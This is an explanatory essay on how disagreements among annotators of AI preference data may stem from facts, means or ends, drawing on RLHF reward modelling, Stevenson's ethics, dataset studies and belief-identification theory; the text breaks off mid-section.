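# Separating disagreements over facts, means and ends in human preference data

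## What does it mean to disagree about facts, means or ends when judging AI answers?

Human preference data are records of people's judgments about which of two AI answers is better. Developers of large language models collect them because much of a chatbot's work can't be checked against a correct answer. Nobody can write a test that marks a condolence letter right or wrong, but most people can choose between two versions. Annotators are the people, paid or invited, who make these judgments, and training a model on their judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers increasingly rely on tasks whose answers a computer can verify, but that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

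Annotators often disagree. They may differ over whether a response contains a false claim, whether readers are likely to misuse it, or how to weigh the reader's freedom against the reader's safety. Better information could in principle settle the first two disagreements, but it might not settle the third. Developers who could tell these cases apart would therefore have some reason to treat them differently. The usual way of training on preferences does not distinguish between them.

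### From a preference pair to a reward model

Preference data consists of preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, and annotators say which response is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on many models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, says he was president as of the model's last update, and recommends checking a recent source. The annotator chose the Ramaphosa response.

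Annotators can record how strongly they prefer a response, as well as which one they prefer. An early interface at Anthropic had an eight-point scale from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, with no option for a tie. But almost everyone reduces such ratings to one chosen response and one rejected response before training, according to Nathan Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. By then the annotator's reason, if it was collected at all, has been lost.

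Developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, the response's score. They then train the main language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

What connects choices to scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Then

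P(annotator prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A gap of 0 means even odds. A gap of 1.1 in A's favor means that annotators pick A about 75% of the time, and a gap of 2.2 means about 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is large when the reward model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one. Each training step changes the model to widen the gap in favor of the chosen response. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature." Some newer methods, the best known being direct preference optimization, train the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Direct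 preference optimization uses the same formula, so it makes the same assumptions.

The formula can also describe a single person's choice, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains. Each annotator has a private utility for each response. When the annotator chooses, a random disturbance shifts each utility a little, and the annotator picks the response with the higher result. If the disturbance follows a Gumbel distribution, the choice probability is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. Two annotators can have different utilities under this model. Developers add the requirement that utilities be the same when they fit a single reward function to everybody's choices together.

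This step is pooled training, which fits one reward model to all annotators' choices, or to their majority vote, as if they shared one scale of quality. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as standard to take the majority vote and treat dissent as noise. According to Liu and colleagues, pooled training assumes that all annotators share the same preference mechanism, so it doesn't matter who supplied a label.

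Pooled training therefore treats a split vote as evidence that the two responses are close in quality. If half the annotators are sure that A is dangerous and the other half are sure that B is condescending, the best-fitting quality gap is zero, the same as for two nearly identical responses between which annotators effectively choose at random. Taking the majority vote first can instead overstate the gap, since a vote of 51 to 49 produces the same label as a vote of 100 to 0.

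A common refinement multiplies the score gap by a reliability parameter, β, for each annotator. An annotator with a high β nearly always picks the higher-scoring response, and one with β near zero picks at random. This is a sensible way to catch careless work, but all annotators still share one scale, and any positive β implies that the annotator picks the higher-scoring response more often than not. The formula can therefore only treat someone who steadily and thoughtfully prefers the other response as unreliable.

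### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

C. L. Stevenson (1963), in *Facts and Values*, a collection whose opening essay dates from 1941, separated two kinds of disagreement. In both, neither person is content to let the difference stand. In disagreement in belief, two people believe things that cannot both be true, as when doctors differ over the cause of an illness. In disagreement in attitude, one person is for something and another is against it, or less in favor, so their attitudes cannot both be satisfied. Stevenson's example is two men planning dinner, one of whom wants to go to a restaurant that the other doesn't like.

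Most real quarrels involve differences in both belief and attitude. In Stevenson's main case, a union wants higher wages and the company does not, but they may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen, or whether the company could pay more and still make a profit. He thought attitudes played the dominant role because they determine which facts are relevant. It may be true that wages were far lower fifty years ago, but the union will dismiss this as irrelevant because learning it would change nobody's mind about wages now. The argument also normally ends once the two sides' attitudes agree, even if some question of fact stays open.

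Settling the facts may bring people's attitudes together, since people often change what they want once they know more. But Stevenson argued that nothing guarantees this. Two people could share every belief, make no error of reasoning, and still have opposing attitudes because of temperament, upbringing or social position. He called this a logical possibility and declined to say how often it happens.

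Annotators can disagree even though, unlike Stevenson's union and company, they rarely meet and so aren't trying to change each other's minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that later philosophers have mostly dropped the condition that someone must want to end the difference. On their looser account, two people disagree if their beliefs cannot both be true or their attitudes cannot both be satisfied, even if neither has heard of the other. Annotators' attitudes conflict in this sense as long as one model has to answer everyone in the same way.

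Stevenson warns that a disagreement about people's attitudes can be a disagreement in belief. If one man thinks most voters will favor a proposed tax and another thinks they won't, they disagree in belief, though they may feel exactly the same about the tax. Likewise, when annotators try to pick the response that most users would want, they disagree about what users want, and a survey of users could show which of them is right.

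### Facts, means and ends

Stevenson's two categories need a further division, because beliefs about an answer's content and beliefs about its effects work very differently in practice. The old philosophical distinction between final and instrumental value provides one. Things with final value are worth having for their own sake, and things with instrumental value are worth having for what they lead to. Medicine has instrumental value, while health, on most views, also has final value. People who agree completely about the value of health can still disagree about the medicine.

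Factual disagreement occurs when annotators differ because they hold different beliefs about what is true, including whether a response's claims are correct. An annotator who believed that Zuma was still president would have picked the other response in the PRISM pair, and briefly checking a news site would have changed that choice.

In instrumental disagreement, annotators want the same outcome but differ on which response would bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who says that complimenting people is good because it gives them healthy self-esteem, and Jones, who says that it is bad because it too often makes them proud. The same dispute can arise in preference data when the prompt contains a beginner's poem and annotators must choose between a warm review and a blunt one.

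In a terminal disagreement, annotators agree on the facts and the likely effects but differ on which outcomes matter, or how much. In Stevenson's example, a boy called John wants to play football. His mother worries about the dangers and doesn't want him to. John agrees with her about the dangers but still wants to play.

By Stevenson's test, instrumental disagreement is also disagreement in belief, since Smith and Jones cannot both be right about what compliments usually do. We should still separate it from factual disagreement because beliefs about consequences are much harder to check. An annotator with a search engine can look up a factual claim before anyone has acted on it. A forecast of effects compares what some unknown reader would do after reading A with what they would do after reading B, and any actual reader gets only one of them. Testing the forecast would require assigning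 responses to users at random and following them up, possibly for months. Even looking up facts is less dependable than it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that assertive wording skews how many factual errors annotators perceive.

The distinction between beliefs and ends also appears in the debate over what AI systems should align with. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, contrasts the preferences that people's behavior reveals with the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed. Moving from revealed to informed preferences should remove factual and instrumental disagreement. It would not remove terminal disagreement because, according to David Hume, whom Gabriel cites, a person with full information and faultless reasoning about means could still have any end, including harming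 themselves or others. Kant, Derek Parfit and others have rejected this, holding that ends can also be rational or irrational. If they are right, some terminal disagreements also involve a mistake. But Gabriel notes that people who think reason can judge ends agree on little about which ends it requires, so their view gives developers little basis for correcting annotators.

The topic of a disagreement doesn't reliably show whether it is about facts, means or ends. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a pair of responses, 356 and 53 words long, to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. An annotator who picks the short one may simply like brevity, which is a terminal preference, though a trivial one. Or the annotator may think the long answer won't help the reader decide, which is a belief about effects. Similarly, a dispute over abortion or immigration can stem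 from disagreement about a statistic.

### Disagreements that fit none of the three

Researchers have listed the problems of data annotation before, but for other purposes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes a list by Sandri and colleagues with four headings: sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) has a similar list and defines subjectivity as dependence on an annotator's "personal values, feelings, or beliefs". The subjectivity heading covers factual, instrumental and terminal disagreement without separating them. The other headings are useful mainly for describing disagreements that fall outside those three kinds.

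Many disagreements fall outside these categories, and much of this remainder comes from underspecification, where the prompt or the instructions allow several readings and annotators answer different questions. Zhang and colleagues give the example prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). In one response, the model introduces itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it prints the command line that such a server would show and waits for input. Annotators who choose differently here may agree about databases and about what users deserve, but interpret the request differently. Instructions to choose the more "helpful" response cause the same problem. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. This case is hard to separate from terminal disagreement,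 since someone may read "helpful" as "supportive" because they care about support.

Disagreements can also come from simple slips, such as when an annotator misreads a response or clicks the wrong button. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who had rated the same response, which only repeated the prompt, 47 out of 100 one time and 1 another time. They suspect that the annotator didn't read carefully when giving the 47.

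Some answers are non-attitudes, meaning they come from people who hold no stable opinion on the question. The term comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Annotators also have to answer whether or not they have a view. One PRISM annotator saw the greeting "Hello" with the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. Those ratings probably don't reflect any belief or value. It is harder to classify the annotator who rated a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a preference formed on the spot, which depended on whether the reply seemed balanced or evasive to the annotator at that moment. The annotator had real reasons for each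 rating but no settled way of weighing them.

### A request for a crash diet

Suppose a user asks for a crash diet. Response A provides one with a warning, while Response B declines and offers a slower plan. Four annotators compare the responses.

Each annotator gives response A 0.5 points for respecting the user's choice. Against this stands the harm that might follow. Let a be the weight that an annotator puts on harm, f the believed chance that the plan is dangerous, and m the believed chance that the user follows it dangerously after reading a given response. Response A is then worth 0.5 − a × f × m(A). Response B is worth −a × f × m(B), because a user who meets with a refusal may find the same plan elsewhere. The annotator prefers A if

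0.5 > a × f × [m(A) − m(B)]

The idea of weighing an evil by its probability goes back at least to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, where Lambert finds it. It is useful here because each kind of disagreement gets its own symbol. A difference in *f* is factual, and a dietitian could largely settle it by reading the plan. A difference in *m* is instrumental, because it concerns what the user will do, and a difference in *a* is terminal.

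| Annotator | a | f | m(A) | m(B) | a × f × [m(A) − m(B)] | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.2 | A |
| 2 (differs on the plan's danger) | 20 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.8 | B |
| 3 (differs on the effect of reading A) | 20 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.0 | B |
| 4 (differs on the weight of harm) | 100 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.0 | B |

Annotators 2, 3 and 4 each differ from annotator 1 in a single number, and each for a different kind of reason, yet all three are recorded as choosing B and rejecting A. Stevenson describes a simpler case of this problem, in which an onlooker sees a chess expert make a weak opening move against a novice. The onlooker can't tell from the move whether the expert believes it is strong or is being charitable.

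Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all four votes, with no other data, gives a gap of log 3, or about 1.1, in favor of B. Taking a majority vote instead leaves one label, for B. Either way, training pushes the language model toward declining.

Now suppose annotator 1's beliefs are correct and everyone becomes convinced of this. Annotator 2's figure drops from 0.8 to 0.2 and annotator 3's from 1.0 to 0.2, so both switch to A. Annotator 4 already shared annotator 1's beliefs and stays with B. The vote changes from 3–1 for B to 3–1 for A, and the fitted gap changes sign, even though nobody's values have changed.

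It could have gone the other way. If annotator 2 is right about the plan's danger and annotator 1 is right about everything else, informing everyone raises annotator 1's figure to 0.8 and the vote becomes unanimous for B. The same happens if annotator 3 is right about the effect of reading response A. And if annotators 2 and 3 had differed from annotator 1 only in putting a weight of 100 on harm, as annotator 4 does, the original vote would still have been 3–1 for B, but sharing annotator 1's beliefs would have left it there. The vote count alone fits all of these cases. (Averaging the annotators' beliefs and weights separately, instead of counting votes, is another option, with complications of its own.)

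The example is also simpler than real data because everyone in it understands the request the same way, reads it carefully and has a view on it. The prompt doesn't give the user's age, so an annotator who pictures a fourteen-year-old might pick B while agreeing with annotator 1 about what an adult should get. Another annotator might click on B by mistake, and a third, with no opinion about diets, might pick it because they tend to choose the shorter response. Each of these votes would look the same as the three already cast for B.

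## What do existing preference datasets show about why annotators disagree?

Most public preference datasets can't show why annotators disagree, because they contain only one label per pair of responses. Either a single annotator judged each pair, or the publishers merged several judgments into one before release. Zhang and colleagues released the individual votes behind two existing datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and read through pairs on which annotators disagreed.

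MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators judged each pair, saying either that the responses were tied or that one was slightly or significantly better. The 189 annotators came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs and roughly 1,000 annotators, who scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences by counting a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

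"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" counts a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. 39% of the pairs in MultiPref diverge, and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, so anyone who trained on it would have seen less disagreement than the annotators expressed.

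### Ten causes of a split vote

Zhang and colleagues listed ten causes of disagreement based on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they would assign the same causes, and a pair could have several. Cohen's kappa for the full set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A measure that gives partial credit for overlapping sets gave 0.68 and 0.62, respectively. This agreement is only moderate, even though the three researchers had helped write the categories.

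Length was the most common cause, playing a part in 38% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and few from errors. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that datasets should preserve disagreement for its own sake. They take Zhang and colleagues' result to mean that under 25% of the disagreements are pure annotation error.

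That reading is doubtful, because the errors on the list are mostly errors in the responses. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a user asks for an efficient way to find a generator of a certain mathematical group. One response recommends Pollard's rho algorithm, which factors numbers, and the other recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Annotators may split over such a pair because some miss a mistake, or because they see the same mistakes and disagree about how much they matter. The list has no category for an annotator's own slip, such as a misclick, and a coder probably couldn't spot one by reading the pair. The 14% and 24% in the errors category therefore don't measure how many votes were slips.

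### Sorting the causes by fact, means and end

The last two columns of this table are an interpretation. Zhang and colleagues did not sort their causes of disagreement into facts, means and ends, and neither dataset was built to test that division.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Likeliest kind | Could also be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | End (taste) | Means: what length helps the reader |
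| Format | 20% | 32% | End (taste) | Means: whether lists are easier to follow |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | End (taste) | Fact: whether a parody matches its model |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Means | Underspecification: who is asking |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Unclear | Any of the three |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Unclear | Any of the three |
| One refusal or another | 20% | 0% | Unclear | Any of the three |
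| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Fact: whether the task can be done | End: how much to value an attempt |
| Errors in responses | 14% | 24% | Fact | End or means: how much an error matters |
| Underspecification | 20% | 22% | None of the three | End, if values shape the reading |

One pair can appear in several rows, so adding up the rows would not give the share of each kind of disagreement. Taken at face value, the table suggests that the most common terminal disagreements in general-purpose preference data are fairly trivial ones about length and layout. Moral conflict is probably concentrated in the safety and refusal rows, and the number of pairs in those rows depends on what users asked. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic collection made to study harmful requests, while HelpSteer2 has almost no disputes over refusals.

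The table could be misleading, however, because a vote for the shorter answer may come from a liking for brevity or from a belief about what helps the reader, as the necklace example showed. MultiPref has about 225 judgments per annotator, which might be enough to find the people who nearly always choose the shorter response. Those judgments would not show why, because someone convinced that readers skim would be just as consistent as someone who finds long answers tiresome. We could tell them apart by showing both good evidence that readers had learned more from the long answer and seeing who switched.

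Disagreements over refusals are even harder to classify. One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says there are none, and the other offers some. As with the crash diet, annotators could disagree about whether mild physical punishment injures or frightens animals, what the owner will do after a flat "no", or how much the harm matters. The coders labeled the pair "safety", which fits all three explanations and so doesn't help to separate them.

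### What reward models learn from divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether pooled training can at least detect that people disagree. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, using majority labels for one version and every individual vote for another. For response pairs held out from training, they recorded the probability each reward model assigned to the response it scored higher. A probability near 0.5 means the model scored the two responses about equally.

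| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Annotators agree on a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

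The models were about as decisive on divided pairs as on agreed ones. On MultiPref they were even a little more decisive where annotators held significant preferences in both directions. Training on every vote made the models less decisive overall but did not separate divided pairs from agreed ones. As noted earlier, an even split fitted on its own gives a score gap of zero, but these pairs were new, so the models had to predict from the text alone whether people would split over them. A single score per response cannot represent that some people love the response and others hate it.

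A distributional reward model gives each response's score a mean and a spread, so the gap between two responses is a bell curve instead of a single number. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted share of each label matches the annotators' actual labels as closely as possible. Suppose that two pairs of responses both have an average gap of zero, so an ordinary reward model would treat them identically. If the standard deviation of the gap is 0.5, the distributional model predicts 68% ties and almost no significant preferences. If it is 2, the model predicts about 20% ties and 45% significant preferences, split evenly between the two responses.

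Zhang and colleagues scored the models as detectors of disagreement using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The ordinary models, trained on majority labels, scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2 when a small score gap was treated as the sign of division, slightly worse than guessing. The best distributional models reached 0.615 and 0.648, though a detector at 0.615 still puts the two pairs in the wrong order nearly four times in ten. The model with means and spreads was as accurate as the ordinary one at predicting which response an annotator would choose.

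Developers often evaluate models by having another language model judge their responses. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner about as often on MultiPref pairs that divided annotators (73.8%) as on pairs they agreed on (73.1%). Where annotators had split over whether to comply with a request, it favored the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. The researchers also used a distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. For 21 of these prompts, the dispute involved refusing, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying response every time. A model designed to refuse whenever some people think an answer is unsafe would lose points for those refusals.

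A distributional model is useful for flagging pairs for closer inspection, but the spread it predicts measures only how much annotators differ. In the crash diet example, the spread would be the same whether they disagreed about how dangerous the plan was or about how much weight to give harm.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Some split votes may not involve two preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four groups: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts and genuine preferences. Constructed preferences are formed on the spot, like the two ratings of the reply about Kanye West. Measurement artifacts come from the annotation process, for example when an annotator misunderstands the task.

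Researchers can test for non-attitudes and constructed preferences by comparing a person's answers with one another. If someone rates the same item very differently on another day, this suggests a non-attitude. If a change of wording moves the rating, the preference was probably constructed. Researchers can also swap the order of two responses, or check whether someone takes a consistent position across several items about the same value.

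Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to existing data. In PRISM, they looked for near-duplicate items that the same annotator had rated at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. Their main analysis found this gap in 136 of 683 candidate pairs (20%), but a robustness check at the same similarity threshold found it in 55% of 43,933 pairs. The estimated rate therefore depends heavily on which pairs they count.

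The researchers then classified by hand the 44 cases in which everything was identical, including the model that wrote the response. They called 25 of them non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artifacts and one a genuine but unsettled view. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also depends on the researchers' own judgment of whether anyone could have a stable preference about such an item. For this reason, they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar formulas as non-attitudes, which seems fair. They did the same with seven of the eight cases involving factual questions, which is less obvious. An annotator might rate a factual answer highly, learn that it was wrong, and mark it down the next time. That would be a change of belief, but it would look the same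 in the ratings as a non-attitude.

The wording test used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. In three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In four other pairs, one prompt was supposed to be clearly worse, but 7.9% of the paired ratings put it more than 15 points lower than the other.

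One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Two of them ask how to tamper with the boron controls of a nuclear reactor. One annotator rated the first 100 and the second 0, which is hard to defend, but the prompts do differ. The first is about rapidly increasing reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the second is about maximizing power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. On average, annotators rated the first 15 points higher. Some may have believed that it described something more dangerous, in which case their ratings reflected a belief about reactors, whether or not it was correct. By contrast, two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives received the same average rating, and only 5% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart.

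The paper claims that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Its appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%, so the counts are safer to use.

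In this simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by theme rather than by repeated ratings. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much an annotator's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of that annotator's ratings. By this measure, someone who judges each privacy prompt on its details, and finds some harmful and others fine, looks less consistent than someone who rates them all as harmful. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias in the unstable answers, but it could equally be a difference between people who judge by topic and people who judge case by case. If so, filtering out inconsistent annotators would remove a point of view along with the noise. They leave open whether filtering would improve reward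 models.

Testing for stability is still worthwhile, since there is little point in asking whether a random answer reflects a belief or a value. But a stable answer could reflect either. An annotator who has been wrong about crash diets for twenty years will give steady ratings, and this scheme would count those ratings as genuine preferences.

### Why the usual taxonomies don't separate beliefs from values

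The 2026 survey *Beyond Consensus* covers more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and groups the causes of disagreement under data, task and annotator. Data factors include poor-quality text and ambiguous language. Task factors include unclear guidelines, the rating scale, fatigue and the order of items. Annotator factors include personality, moral values, group identity and inconsistency. In one finding the survey cites, annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Most of the response-style causes that Zhang and colleagues list would count as annotator factors, while underspecified prompts would fall under data or task.

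The survey's discussion of annotator factors covers people's values but not their factual beliefs. The closest category is "epistemic uncertainty", which the survey lists under data, as if it were a property of the text. This is largely because the survey organizes the sources of disagreement around what a statistical model can represent. Many of the models it reviews represent each annotator by a string of numbers learned from that person's labels. Two annotators who reject the same responses get similar numbers, even if one is misinformed about how dangerous they are and the other cares more about harm. This difference usually doesn't matter for predicting the next label, but it does for predicting what would happen if the first annotator learned the truth.

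Other schemes mainly help developers decide which labels to keep. Xu and colleagues separate legitimate variation from annotation errors, which come from carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface. A sincere false belief fits neither category well. The annotator who still thinks that Jacob Zuma is president was careful and followed the instructions, yet few people would want to keep that label as legitimate variation.

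Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, come closer to matching each cause of disagreement to a remedy. They propose better training for operational failures, in which annotators misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, clearer wording for ambiguous policies, and deliberation about whose views to include for plural values. They acknowledge that the last two causes are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. They infer each annotator's rules from safety labels alone. Software first marks which concepts, such as weapons or medical advice, appear in a text, and a simple model then learns which combinations of concepts lead that annotator to label a text "unsafe".

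Applying the method to DICES, a set of 350 conversations with a chatbot, each rated for safety by 123 people, showed that some annotators were judging the whole conversation when they should have judged only the chatbot's reply. Comparing only totals would probably have missed this.

The method can't show whether a rule comes from a belief or a value. In one test, Oesterling and colleagues instructed a language model to label text as "Alice", who treats weapons as safe, and as "Bob", who treats drugs as safe. The method recovered the difference, but it would have produced the same rule for an Alice who thought the information about weapons was useless to criminals and for an Alice who didn't mind if they used it. The same problem arises with real people in a conversation from DICES. The chatbot suggested something like tea for a cough, and most college-educated annotators called this unsafe,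 while most of those with a high school education or less called it safe. Oesterling and colleagues present the case as an example of plural values, but it could just as well be a disagreement about medicine.

### Datasets that record reasons

Some newer datasets record more than which response the annotator chose. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) adds data on how annotators read the prompt and responses, which could help identify people who chose without reading. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) attaches reasons to 18,319 choices, but GPT-4o guessed these reasons after being shown what the user had chosen.

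*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, has 40,476 pairs, and three to five annotators judged each one and wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. Wang and colleagues searched the justifications for keywords. About 49% contained a word associated with correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and 31% contained one associated with length. For science and mathematics prompts, the share for correctness rose to 62%. This suggests that annotators often justify their choices by appealing to facts, although "missing" can also describe an answer that is true but too short.

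The justifications are limited evidence of why annotators disagree, because Wang and colleagues kept only the three judgments on each pair that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. They also removed potentially unsafe prompts, which probably eliminated most disputes over refusals. Annotators could search the web to check claims, which probably settled some factual disagreements before they gave their judgments. With these steps, the weighted kappa for agreement between annotators was 0.89, compared with 0.39 for HelpSteer2 when Zhang and colleagues included the pairs that annotators were divided on.

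The guidelines also influenced the reasons annotators gave. They ranked overall helpfulness first and correctness second, and told annotators to lean toward the shorter response if two responses seemed tied, so an annotator who cites brevity may be following instructions. Every justification had to open with a set phrase stating which response was better and by how much, and annotators were to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that". The first-person rule makes the justifications tidier, but it discourages annotators from saying whether they are reporting a fact, a guess about the reader or their own preference.

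## Can the kind of disagreement be read off from choices alone?

In general, an annotator's choices aren't enough to show both what that person believes and what they care about, even if there are thousands of them, and collecting more doesn't help. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether any amount of the data could settle which of several explanations is right. Choices only determine combinations of belief and value, so developers have to add assumptions or collect some other kind of data to separate the two.

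### Two annotators who always choose alike

In the crash diet example, annotator 2 put a weight of 20 on harm and saw a 0.8 chance that the plan was dangerous. Suppose annotator 5 cares twice as much about harm but thinks any given plan is half as likely to be dangerous. Both think that reading the plan raises the chance that a user follows it dangerously by 0.05. As before, each picks response A when the expected extra harm is below 0.5.

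| Plan in response A | Chance of danger, annotator 2 (weight 20) | Chance of danger, annotator 5 (weight 40) | Expected extra harm, both | Both pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash diet | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | B |
| Laxative tea | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | B |
| Weekend fast | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | A |

Adding more plans wouldn't distinguish the two annotators if annotator 5's estimate is always half of annotator 2's. Repeating the question wouldn't help either, since the Bradley-Terry formula gives both the same 43% chance of picking A for the crash diet. But if both became convinced that the crash diet had a 0.3 chance of being dangerous, annotator 2's expected harm would fall to 0.3 and annotator 2 would switch to A, while annotator 5's would fall only to 0.6 and annotator 5 would stay with B.

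Beliefs about effects create the same ambiguity. An annotator who puts half as much weight on harm as annotator 2, but thinks that reading the plan has twice the effect, would also make identical choices. So the same choices can reflect a factual, an instrumental or a terminal difference.

The choices do rule out some weights. If we know the effect of reading the plan, annotator 2's choice frequencies for the crash diet fix the product of weight and probability at 16. A probability can't exceed 1, so the weight must be at least 16. But the weight has no upper limit. For example, a weight of 1,600 with a 1% chance of danger fits equally well.

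### State-dependent utility

Economists met this problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. Someone who will pay at most $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains seems to think that rain has a 10% chance. But this inference fails if their utility is state-dependent, meaning that money is worth more or less to them when it rains than when it doesn't.

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralyzed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she might value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her in that case, her indifference implies that she gives him about an 82%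 chance of recovering, and if it is worth nine times as much, a 50% chance.

The general result takes one line of algebra. Write μ(s) for the probability that a person gives to state s of the world, and u(x, s) for the utility of outcome x in that state. The expected utility of an option that leads to outcome x(s) in each state is

Σ μ(s) × u(x(s), s)

If we replace μ with any other probabilities μ′ and multiply the utilities in each state by μ(s)/μ′(s), every term in the sum stays the same, and so does every choice. This result assumes that the person maximizes expected utility, gives every state a nonzero probability, and may value an outcome differently in different states. It holds even if we know the person's choice between every possible pair of options.

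Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory underlies much of this work, got a unique set of beliefs by assuming that utility is the same in every state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains that no choice can test this assumption, because the rescaled version also satisfies all of Savage's conditions on choices. According to Tsakas, Savage wrote to the economist Robert Aumann that the difficulty was serious but that he was "willing to live with it" for the time being.

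Baccelli thinks that economists have overstated how general the problem is, since it affects some alternatives to expected utility less. That doesn't help with annotators 2 and 5, who maximize expected utility. Baccelli argued in an earlier paper that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices, such as preferences about hypothetical situations.

### When people may also make mistakes

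Annotators 2 and 5 both pursue their goals perfectly, given what they believe. The problem gets worse if people may also reason badly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R, which gives their goals, and a "planner" p, which turns those goals into behavior. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R).

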